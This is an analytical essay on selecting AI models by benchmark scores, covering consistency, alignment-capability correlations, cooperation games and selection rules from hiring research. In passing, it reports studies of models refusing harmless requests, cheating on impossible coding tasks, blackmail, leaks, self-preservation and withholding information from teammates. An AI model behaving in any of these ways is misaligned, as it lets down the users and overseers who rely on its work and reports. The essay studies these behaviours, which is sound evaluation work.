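A model can also fail without any attack, by getting a simple question right once and wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 easy questions in groups of four. Each group has an original question and three close variants, which might change the names or the layout. Many questions involve a picture, such as one where the task is to count the coffee mugs without steam rising from them.

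Each model answered every question six times. The strictest measure is the chance that four randomly chosen answers to each of the four questions would all be right, which makes 16 right answers in a row. If c of the six answers to a question are right, its contribution is

chance that all four are right = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the group's score. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers to a group therefore has 96% accuracy on it but a consistency score of only 33%.

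The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Their consistency averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. For every group, at least one of 16 answers was right. A model's best performance is a poor guide to how reliably it performs, as with the supermarket cashiers.

If mistakes were scattered at random, a model that got 97% of answers right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time, rather than 86%. The top models' mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a few groups of questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. A company whose work involves no pictures might see far fewer mistakes.

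The questions are also harder for models than a random set of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of a few test models got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and for 63% of questions, all four people who tried them got the right answer. The consistency scores are therefore no evidence that the best models are less reliable than people on these tasks.

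The comparison between stronger and weaker models matters more for choosing by score. The top five models' consistency was 8 to 20 percentage points below the best possible performance, while the largest gap among all 18 models was 80 points. Single-answer accuracy and consistency come from the same responses, so they will rise together to some extent. Still, these results show no sign that buyers sacrifice consistency by picking the highest scorer. Buyers are more likely to make the mistake of assuming that a model with a 97% score will get a simple job right every time.

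### One trait or several?

If honesty, safety and robustness all reflect one underlying quality, a company could measure one of them and learn something about the rest. If that quality were also positively correlated with capability, choosing models by capability would improve most of these traits together. If the traits are separate, a good result on one is little evidence about the others.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the best evidence for a single quality. It tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including flattery, privacy protection and accepting correction. Many scenarios run over several turns, with a simulated user who pushes harder if the model starts to yield. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and in a check on 50 scenarios its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score.

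Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and they averaged 0.54. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variation and the second for 7.8%. Only self-preservation had a negative weight on the first component, and that weight (−0.11) is too close to zero to mean much with 24 models.

Among the 19 models with a score on Epoch AI's capability index, the general alignment score correlated with capability at +0.72. If that correlation held in a pool of twenty models, choosing the most capable one would raise expected alignment by about 1.35 standard deviations over the pool's average. That choice would still leave weaknesses, particularly in robustness, which was the lowest-scoring category for 14 of the 24 models, including the best three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came first overall, averaged 4.88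 for safety but 4.03 for robustness.

A larger study found no single quality. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and had complete enough results to analyse the structure for 134. Their method comes from educational testing. Instead of simply counting safe answers, it estimates a level θ for each model, along with how hard each question is (b) and how sharply it separates models (a):

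chance of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose level equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering safely. When *a* is large, models slightly above that level nearly always answer safely, and those slightly below nearly always fail to.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's level on each of eight benchmarks, then looked for factors that would explain the correlations between benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), while contextual harm and refusal strictness correlated at 0.65. A different rule for choosing the number of factors gave only two, so the exact number is less certain than the finding that one isn't enough.

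Within the refusal factor, models that refused more harmful requests on two benchmarks tended to do worse on a third, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A developer who chose a model by its average score on several refusal tests could therefore end up with one that refuses ordinary users' harmless requests, even though its "safety" score had improved.

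In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a common factor in the results of many alignment tests on the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107. The first component captured 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in scrambled data, so the tests share something, but much less than in Petrova and Burden's study.

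The same paper also reports an experiment, which can test cause and effect more directly than correlations across finished models can. The researchers trained two versions of a model with the same amount of computation. In one version, they replaced 5% of the training material with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. That version did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users, and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. When the extra conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests in other fields, including tests of deception and of cheating on impossible coding tasks.

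Training for good behaviour can therefore improve it in several areas together, even though test scores for those areas correlate only weakly across OpenAI's released models. This means the correlation between capability and alignment depends partly on which developers do such training.

### Why the studies disagree

The table gives the shift that each correlation implies for the best of twenty candidates. Positive numbers mean better behaviour.

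| Trait | Measure of capability | Models | Correlation | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not lying (MASK) | Training computation | 27 | −0.60 | −1.12 |
| Not lying (MASK) | LiveBench | 24 | +0.47 | +0.88 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | MMLU and GPQA | 21 | −0.44 | −0.82 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | MMLU and GPQA | 40 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | MMLU and GPQA | 41 | +0.34 | +0.64 |
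| General alignment score | Epoch AI's index | 19 | +0.72 | +1.35 |

Most of these pools are small. If two traits are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of 20 independent models will usually fall between −0.44 and +0.44. The range is about ±0.31 with 40 models and ±0.17 with 134, but it is much wider with only seven. The audit at first found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between a test of recognising harmless records of an agent's work and a test of refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

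Models from the same developer aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater than these ranges suggest. In the comparison of 18 models, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer was left out. In Petrova and Burden's ranking, Anthropic and OpenAI models took the first five places and Mistral models took the last three. The +0.72 may largely reflect how a few companies train their models. A buyer can use it to choose among those companies, but it doesn't predict what will happen when one of them chooses among its own checkpoints.

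For that choice, correlations within a developer are more relevant, and the audit calculated them for six:

| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
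| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

There are too few models to conclude that capability correlates positively with good behaviour at Anthropic and OpenAI and negatively at Mistral. With five models, a correlation of 0.7 or more, positive or negative, occurs by chance nearly a quarter of the time. With four, the ranking by behaviour exactly reverses the ranking by capability by chance one time in 24. The average correlations are near zero, but they combine very different figures, so they are weak evidence that the correlation is near zero at any particular company. These comparisons are also between released models, and checkpoints of one model could follow a different pattern.

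Differences between pools also help explain why OpenAI's tests correlate so weakly with each other. The company's recent models probably differ less from each other in overall alignment than models from nine developers do, and a narrower range weakens correlations. But a change in the mix of developers doesn't seem to explain why the audit's blackmail result weakened. When the researchers drew groups of 21 models from the larger pool, keeping the original mix of developers, the typical correlation was −0.17 rather than −0.44.

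Comparisons of safety with capability can depend as much on the choice of benchmarks as on the choice of models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly did. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often agreed weakly or not at all, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders.

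Some benchmarks may measure something other than the trait they are named for. One well-known bias benchmark includes a question that mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which is strong. The right response is that the text doesn't say. A model might pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this benchmark correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias.

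The way a test is scored also affects which models look good. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two tests tended to agree more if they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than if they were meant to measure the same thing. Grading by a language model had a particularly strong effect. Petrova and Burden used the same judge and similar scenarios for all 37 behaviours, so part of their general factor may come from the shared method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used eight benchmarks with several kinds of scoring, which would make a single factor harder to find. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement between tests as proof that the tests are bad, because a word like "safety" may cover several unrelated things.

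Two features of a test can push its correlation with capability in opposite directions. Counting failure or confusion as good behaviour makes weak models look better than they are. For example, MASK gives credit for having no consistent belief, and AgentHarm, the audit's test of harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B got the top score on AgentHarm among 18 models, despite being one of the least capable. Capable models get inflated scores when the safe answer requires knowledge or careful reading, as in the question about the gym.

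The correlation between a safety benchmark and capability can depend on the scoring formula. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Its official score, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct, correlated with MMLU at +0.76. The share of safe records the model correctly passed, calculated from the same responses, correlated with MMLU at only +0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an official score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

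A company that wants to know whether choosing models by benchmark score leads it to less safe ones should therefore count refusals, failed attempts and unreadable responses separately before calculating any correlation. If the most capable candidates seem more dangerous only because weaker ones tried the same harmful tasks and failed, a weaker model would be less able to do harm but just as likely to attempt it.

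## Solo scores and the ability to work with others

Most benchmarks test a model on its own, but companies increasingly run several models together or have them work with people. Among human workers, ability has a weak positive correlation with helpfulness to colleagues. Researchers have tested AI models for both skill at working together and willingness to give something up for a group. A model can have one without the other.

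### Two copies of a model share a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes drawn as grids of symbols. Each model first solved mazes alone with the full map. It then worked alone with two incomplete maps of the same maze, each with about half the squares hidden, and had to combine them. Finally, two copies of the model each got one of the incomplete maps and had to find the route by talking. They could move only when both agreed, and they had up to 50 turns.

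The score measures how much of the route they completed:

score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance remaining at the end. Reaching the goal scores 1 and making no progress scores 0.

Half of the models scored almost perfectly alone with the full map. Splitting the map hurt only about a third of them when they worked alone, but nearly all did worse in pairs. Some of the failures were simple misunderstandings. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row then column and the other read them as column then row. The mistake wasn't obvious at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

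Solo scores can still be a good way to choose a partner even if models score lower in pairs. If every model lost 0.2 points, the best solo model would still be the best in a pair. Larger models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to do better in pairs. There were exceptions. For example, Grok 3 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, lost the most.

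The solo score was less useful for choosing among models that could solve the mazes alone. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini both could, but o3 did far better in pairs. Harder mazes might have separated them in the solo test too.

A pair's score also depended on which model started. Together, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 started, it set out a coordinate system and requested the missing squares. When it went second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker models, so some of the gap may be easy to close.

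The same model can be a good partner in one task and a poor one in another. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To separate unhelpfulness from lack of skill, the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

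### What one model adds to a team

In October 2026, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, measured teamwork by removing one model at a time:

contribution of a model = team's score with it − team's score without it

If a team scores 80% with a model and 75% without it, the model contributes 5 points. Feng and colleagues call this contribution the model's compositional strength. They tested five pools of three to eight models on 12 datasets, using 12 methods of combining models. Some methods send each question to one model, some have the models debate, and others train them to work together.

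The researchers compared models' contributions with their solo scores in 15 combinations of pool and method type. They found no significant relation in 12, and in the other three the correlation was at most 0.29 in absolute value. They conclude that a model's leaderboard rank is a poor guide to its value to a team.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, partly because a strong model can look useless if another model on the team is equally good. Suppose models A and B both answer the same 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and model C answers only 10 correctly, all of them questions that A and B get wrong. The team gets a question right if any member does.

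| Model | Right answers alone | Team's loss without it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The weakest model contributes the most by the removal measure. The Shapley value, which averages what a model adds over every order in which the team could be assembled, gives A and B much more credit. Feng and colleagues define compositional strength by the Shapley value and use removal as an estimate that takes less computation. In their test on a pool of four models, the estimate's rank correlation with the exact value was only 0.42.

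The removal measure is useful for estimating what a team would lose by dropping a member. But a company choosing a new member would learn more by trying each candidate in the same place on the team and comparing the team's scores.

A second problem is that each correlation mixes results from different datasets. Suppose that on an easy dataset, models A and B score 90 and 80 alone and add 2 points and 1 point, respectively, to the team's score. On a hard dataset, they score 50 and 40 alone and add 6 and 5 points. A scores higher alone and adds more on both datasets, but the rank correlation across the four results is −0.6. Something like this may well have happened, because collaboration helped much more with coding than with answering questions.

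The significance test also shuffled results only within each model. If one model was consistently better than the others both alone and in teams, it kept that advantage in every shuffle, so the advantage couldn't make the result significant, even though it is what a buyer comparing models wants to know about.

A narrow range of ability within a pool may also have weakened the correlations. One pool had three models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, whose abilities are probably close together. All three significant results came from the two pools of specialised and academic models. But another pool ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to a model with 30 billion parameters and showed no significant relation, so a narrow range is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

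The study is good evidence that adding another top scorer to a strong team may help little, but much weaker evidence that high-scoring models make no better partners than low-scoring ones.

### Training a model to work alone

Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.6 27B with each of two standard methods that reward a model for its own correct answers, and put it in a team with three larger models that they left unchanged. Across 24 combinations of task and team method, one training method improved the team's score in 19 and the other in 21, so training for solo performance usually made the model a better teammate.

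There were exceptions. On a multilingual test, one of the methods raised the model's solo score by 6.2 points but lowered a team's score by 3.6. Luck may account for part of this drop, which was the largest in 48 comparisons and, with 500 questions, is only about 1.5 standard errors. On a set of olympiad problems that the model hadn't trained on, the team scored 20 and 25 points lower with the models trained by the two methods than with the untrained model. These drops are large, but the set has only 40 problems.

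When the researchers rewarded the model for the team's result instead, the team improved in all 24 combinations. The average gain was 4.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the team method, compared with 1.1 to 2.9 points for the two solo methods. The model usually got better at working alone as well. In this experiment, training for solo scores usually improved the team by less than training for team results did, and only occasionally made it worse.

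### Reasoning models in public goods games

A skilled partner may still be unwilling to give something up for the group. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this with economic games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In their public goods game, four players each choose whether to keep 100 points or contribute them to a common project. The game doubles all contributions and splits them evenly among the four. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200 points. But each player gets back only 50 of the 100 points they contribute, so they earn 50 more by keeping them, whatever the others do.

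The researchers compared models with and without extended reasoning from four developers, running the game 100 times for each:

| Developer | Contributed without extended reasoning | Contributed with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (same model, extended thinking) |

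Some of these pairs differ in more than reasoning. However, making GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning also reduced its contributions from 96% to 33%, so reasoning itself had an effect. Over ten rounds, groups of four copies of GPT-4o earned about five times as much as groups of four copies of o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed.

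*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round, and could join a group whose members rewarded or punished each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, GPT-4o 13.7 and o1-mini 5.4. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while none of the four ordinary models ever contributed that little.

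More reasoning did not always go with less cooperation in their results. The average contribution from o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest, although the last figure comes from a single run.

Later studies with more models haven't found a general effect of reasoning on cooperation. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in six games. On average, reasoning versions were no less cooperative than the others. Larger models were slightly more cooperative, with a tenfold increase in size moving play about 5% to 6% of the way from the selfish outcome to the best one for the group. With size taken into account, scores on a mathematics benchmark had no detectable relation to cooperation.

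*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of the variation than size or reasoning did. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, cooperated about 40% of the time with or without extended thinking. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive versions of Google's Flash models. A buyer who always chose the latest small model would therefore have got less cooperation from OpenAI and more from Google.

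The cooperation rates across the full range of models are not directly comparable, because the largest models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played each other. Opponents' behavior can greatly affect a model's rate. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had not. GPT-5 Nano's opponents don't explain its low rate, though, since it cooperated only 2% of the time even after they had cooperated.

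### Do the games measure selfishness?

Neither of the 2025 studies told the models whether to maximise their own points or the group's. A model might therefore treat the game as an economics exam question, where the textbook answer is to contribute nothing. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o's list of reasoning steps ended with ensuring self-interest, a goal that the prompt had not set.

Other studies also suggest that models' choices depend on how they interpret the task. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares games with identical payoffs, presented either as business or as sharing between friends. It estimates that the sharing version raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points, but it reconstructs this figure from published results instead of running new games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models cooperated less when the prompt emphasised their differences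 from their partner rather than their similarities. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tried to measure models' social preferences directly, but the models' answers changed with the prompt and, on average, were unrelated to how they played.

Some models may not understand the game. In a "harmony game", a player scores highest by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that three newer reasoning models always cooperated, while models without extended reasoning did not. An older model's choices may therefore not show how generous it is.

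However, behaviour in the games does seem to carry over to other work. Kumar and colleagues had the same models analyse data and write scientific reports in teams with a shared budget. Models that had put more effort into a coordination game produced more accurate reports, even after the researchers allowed for general ability. This might reflect a habit of treating group tasks as joint work, which would matter to a buyer whether or not it counts as generosity.

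A buyer can test for misunderstanding by stating the group's goal and running the task again. If the model then cooperates, a clearer instruction may be enough. In the experiment where models lost nothing by helping, the instructions already stated the goal, and some capable models still withheld information. In a case like that, the buyer might need a different model or further training.

### Working with people

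*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) separates a person's contribution to joint work from the model's, using data from 667 people who answered questions alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The people who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI, and the highest estimate of the correlation between the two abilities was 0.64. People who were better at working out what information the AI had got more from it, but they were no better at solving problems alone.

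This separation concerns the people's skills. Two models are too few to test whether a model's solo score is also separate from its ability to help. But the results suggest that solo scores can exaggerate the practical difference between models. Alone, GPT-4o got 71% of questions right and Llama 39%, a gap of 32 points. GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16, a gap of 8, and the margins of error overlapped. Llama helped even though it did worse alone than the average person, who got 55.5%.

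A good partner also has to know when to involve the other person. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each controlled a figure in the same maze. The team won when either figure reached the target, and on each turn the model chose which of them would move. GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B solved at least 98% of the mazes alone. They almost always took the first move themselves when their own route was at least as short as the person's, and gave it to the person about 80% of the time when the person's route was shorter.

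Command R solved only 22% of the mazes alone and showed no such pattern. Over whole games it gave the person 60% to 65% of the moves, largely regardless of who was closer. Counting only how often each model involved the person might make Command R look like the most collaborative of the four.

In this study, models that did better alone were also better at sharing the work, but the evidence is limited. Only four people took part, all of whom had co-written the paper, and the model could see the whole maze while the person could see only part of it.

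### Selecting hens one at a time or by the cage

Poultry breeders have found that breeding from the individual hens that lay the most eggs can lower the group's total egg production. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop may also be the ones that peck and injure the others.

Breeders therefore distinguish a hen's direct effect on her own output from her social effect on each cage-mate. If d is her direct effect, s is her social effect and n is the number of hens in the cage, then

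effect on the cage's output = d + (n − 1) × s

Suppose an aggressive hen lays 20 more eggs a year than average but causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay 5 fewer. The cage produces 20 fewer eggs overall (8 × 5 − 20), although she looks like the best layer in it.

The geneticist William Muir tried selecting whole cages instead. Each cage held nine hens with the same father, and Muir kept or rejected the family based on how the group did. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports that mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. That was about the same as among unselected hens living alone, which suggests that hens were no longer killing many of their cage-mates. This fall in deaths would raise a cage's egg output even if the survivors laid no faster.

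Muir's comparison group was an unselected line, so the experiment doesn't directly compare group selection with individual selection. In an experiment that did compare the two, using the plant *Arabidopsis*, leaf area responded to group selection but not to individual selection.

Selecting individuals works well when they don't affect each other. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* notes that breeders' older methods assumed this and treated animals housed alone and in groups the same way. If s is zero for every hen, choosing the best layers also produces the best cages. This is also true on average if s varies but is unrelated to the score used for selection.

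Group selection also works best when group members are closely related, according to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. The birds Muir caged together were at least half-sisters. A team of copies of one model is an even simpler case, because choosing the best team also chooses the model.

A solo benchmark resembles testing each hen in her own cage, since a model has no partner it could harm to raise its score. Selecting by that score could still produce poor partners if models with higher solo ability tended to have worse effects on others, but the mazes and most of the training results suggest the opposite. The comparison with hens fits better when models earn their scores in a shared setting. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, a developer choosing by individual earnings would have picked o1 over GPT-4o, but groups with more copies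 of o1 earned less.

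## Selection rules that protect traits the score omits

Muir reduced deaths among his hens by changing what he selected, and a company choosing an AI model can change its selection rule too. Psychologists have compared several rules for hiring people on more than one quality. To see how each rule would affect coding score and honesty, suppose that the two are unrelated among the twenty candidate models and that the company can now test for honesty. Choosing the top scorer gains, on average, 1.87 standard deviations in coding score and nothing in honesty.

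### A shortlist of five

The company could instead shortlist the five best coders, test their honesty and take the most honest. Each of the five is equally likely to win, so the winner's expected score is the average of the top five places among twenty:

(1.867 + 1.408 + 1.131 + 0.921 + 0.745) / 5 = 1.21

The chosen model's expected honesty is that of the best of five models, 1.16 standard deviations above average. On the example's scales, it scores about 66 in coding and 82 in honesty, compared with 69 and 70 for the top scorer. Some of the 3.3-point difference in coding is luck, so with a reliability of 0.64, the expected loss of real ability is 2.1 points.

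A shortlist also helps if models that code better tend to be less honest. With a correlation of −0.3, the top scorer would be 5.6 points less honest than the pool's average, while the shortlist's winner would be about 7.6 points more honest.

These figures assume that the company measures honesty without error. With a real test,

average gain in honesty = 1.16 × r

where r is the correlation between the test results and the models' actual honesty. If chance is the only problem, r is the square root of the test's reliability. Suppose a model is honest 70% of the time and the company asks it 20 questions. The standard error of the result is about 10 points, which is as large as the real differences between models, so the reliability is only about 0.5.

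| Questions per model | Reliability | Gain in honesty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 10.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 11.6 |

Adding questions to an honesty test helps little if the test measures the wrong thing. Among people, maximum performance (how well they do when trying their hardest) correlates at about 0.42 with typical performance. If honesty in a test were correlated that weakly with honesty in ordinary work, an unlimited number of questions would gain the company only 4.9 points, and it would still give up the same amount of coding ability.

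### Totals and minimum standards

Another option is compensatory selection on a total. eCampusOntario's *Common Decision-Making Models*, a textbook chapter on hiring, recommends that managers use their experience to set the weight of each score. If the company gives coding and honesty equal weight, the best of twenty models is 1.87 standard deviations above average on the total, and its expected gain on each quality is

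1.87 / √2 = 1.32

Choosing by the total beats the shortlist on both qualities, because the company can pick a model that came seventh in coding but is exceptionally honest. However, the company has to test all twenty models for honesty instead of five.

Badly chosen weights can make a combined score less predictive than a single test. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* examines when equal weights cancel the benefit of adding a second test. Suppose the coding score correlates at 0.5 with accepted bug fixes, a second test correlates at 0.2, and the two tests are uncorrelated. With the best weights, the combined score correlates at 0.54 with accepted fixes. With equal weights, it correlates at (0.5 + 0.2)/√2, or 0.495, so the company would do slightly better using the coding score alone.

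A third option is to set a minimum standard for honesty. Personnel psychologists call a series of such standards "multiple hurdles", because candidates must pass each test to take the next. The company could test the models' honesty in order of benchmark score, starting with the highest, and choose the first with an honesty level of at least 70. Half of the models meet this standard, so it would need to test only two on average.

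| Rule | Coding score | Honesty | Models tested for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | +1.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score with honesty of at least 70 | +1.52 | +0.80 | 2 on average |
| Highest equally weighted total | +1.32 | +1.32 | 20 |
| Most honest of the top five | +1.21 | +1.16 | 5 |
| Highest score with honesty of at least 80 | +0.80 | +1.53 | 6 on average |

(Gains are in standard deviations, and assume that the company measures honesty without error.)

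Ock and Oswald (2018), in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, simulated hiring by total score and by hurdles, where applicants must pass one test to take the next. Selecting by total score produced better-performing hires in most conditions, but hurdles cost less because fewer applicants took every test. For AI models, this saving matters much more if the honesty test takes experts a week than if it runs automatically.

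About one time in twenty, selecting by the equally weighted total yields a model of below-average honesty, because outstanding coding makes up for it. A minimum standard prevents this, apart from measurement error. Unlike a total, it can also reject the whole pool, which would happen about 3% of the time with a minimum of 80. If the developer regards a trait as essential, training another model may be better than releasing the least bad of the twenty.

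### Trade-off curves

To use a weighted total, the company has to decide in advance how much a point of honesty is worth. *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) suggests looking at the available trade-offs before deciding. A choice is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The paper's method finds the Pareto-optimal weightings of a set of hiring tests and plots them as a curve.

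In their example, an employer hires 15% of applicants using a cognitive test, a structured interview, a conscientiousness test and a questionnaire about applicants' backgrounds. A quarter of the applicants are Black, and the employer wants both good job performance and a hiring rate for Black applicants that is closer to the rate for white applicants.

| Expected performance of those hired | Black hiring rate / white hiring rate | Weight on the cognitive test |
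|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.47 | 0.80 | 0 |

Giving up the first 5% of the performance gain increases the number of Black applicants hired by about half. Further increases require giving up much more performance. Poor weights can also sacrifice a lot of performance unnecessarily. At the same hiring ratio of 0.48, the worst weighting gives an expected performance of only 0.52.

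The curve for the twenty models has a similar shape. If coding and honesty are unrelated, the best attainable combinations satisfy

(coding gain)² + (honesty gain)² = 1.87²

Accepting a 5% smaller coding gain (1.77 instead of 1.87) raises honesty by 0.58. On the example's scales, the company loses half a point of coding and gains almost six points of honesty, a trade that a buyer who considers only the score would miss.

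Coding and honesty don't conflict in this example, but the best coder is rarely also the most honest model, so a company that wants both has to give up some of one. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2008) make the same point about hiring in *Pareto-optimal predictor composite formation*, that there is a trade-off between two goals because they are different, even when they aren't opposed.

A buyer can apply the Pareto rule to a list of twenty models by crossing out any model that another one beats on every quality. If the qualities are unrelated, this leaves between three and four models on average when there are two qualities, about seven when there are three, and nearly all of them when there are dozens. The rule removes clearly bad choices, but someone still has to decide how much honesty matters relative to the other qualities.

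### Treating close scores as equal

Score banding, which Wayne Cascio, James Outtz, Sheldon Zedeck and Irwin Goldstein proposed in 1991, starts from the error in the score. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, give the formula:

band width = C × SD × √(1 − reliability) × √2

Here SD is the standard deviation of the scores. Multiplying it by √(1 − reliability) gives the standard error of one score, and √2 allows for the comparison of two. C sets the level of confidence, with 1.96 for 95%. An employer treats everyone within one band of the top score as equally qualified and chooses among them on other grounds, such as experience or diversity. For the coding benchmark,

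1.96 × 5 × 0.6 × 1.41 = 8.3 points

The leader scored 69, so the band runs down to about 61 and typically contains nine of the twenty models. The company could then choose the most honest of the nine. Public leaderboards group tied models into leading tiers for similar reasons.

Frank Schmidt, a personnel psychologist, objected in 1991 that all banding is illogical. In the example, banding treats models that scored 69 and 61 as equal but models that scored 61 and 60 as different. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* (1995) acknowledges this inconsistency but argues that many other measurement and decision systems share it. Letter grades, for instance, separate an 89 from a 90 in the same way.

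A more serious problem is that banding treats scores as equal when they are only too close to tell apart reliably. The best estimate is still that a model scoring 69 has about five points more real coding ability than one scoring 61 (0.64 × 8). Bands are also very wide when tests are noisy. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* finds that with moderate or low reliability, a band is likely to be wider than the test's standard deviation and to include much of the applicant pool. By the formula above, a 95% band is wider than the standard deviation whenever reliability is below 0.87.

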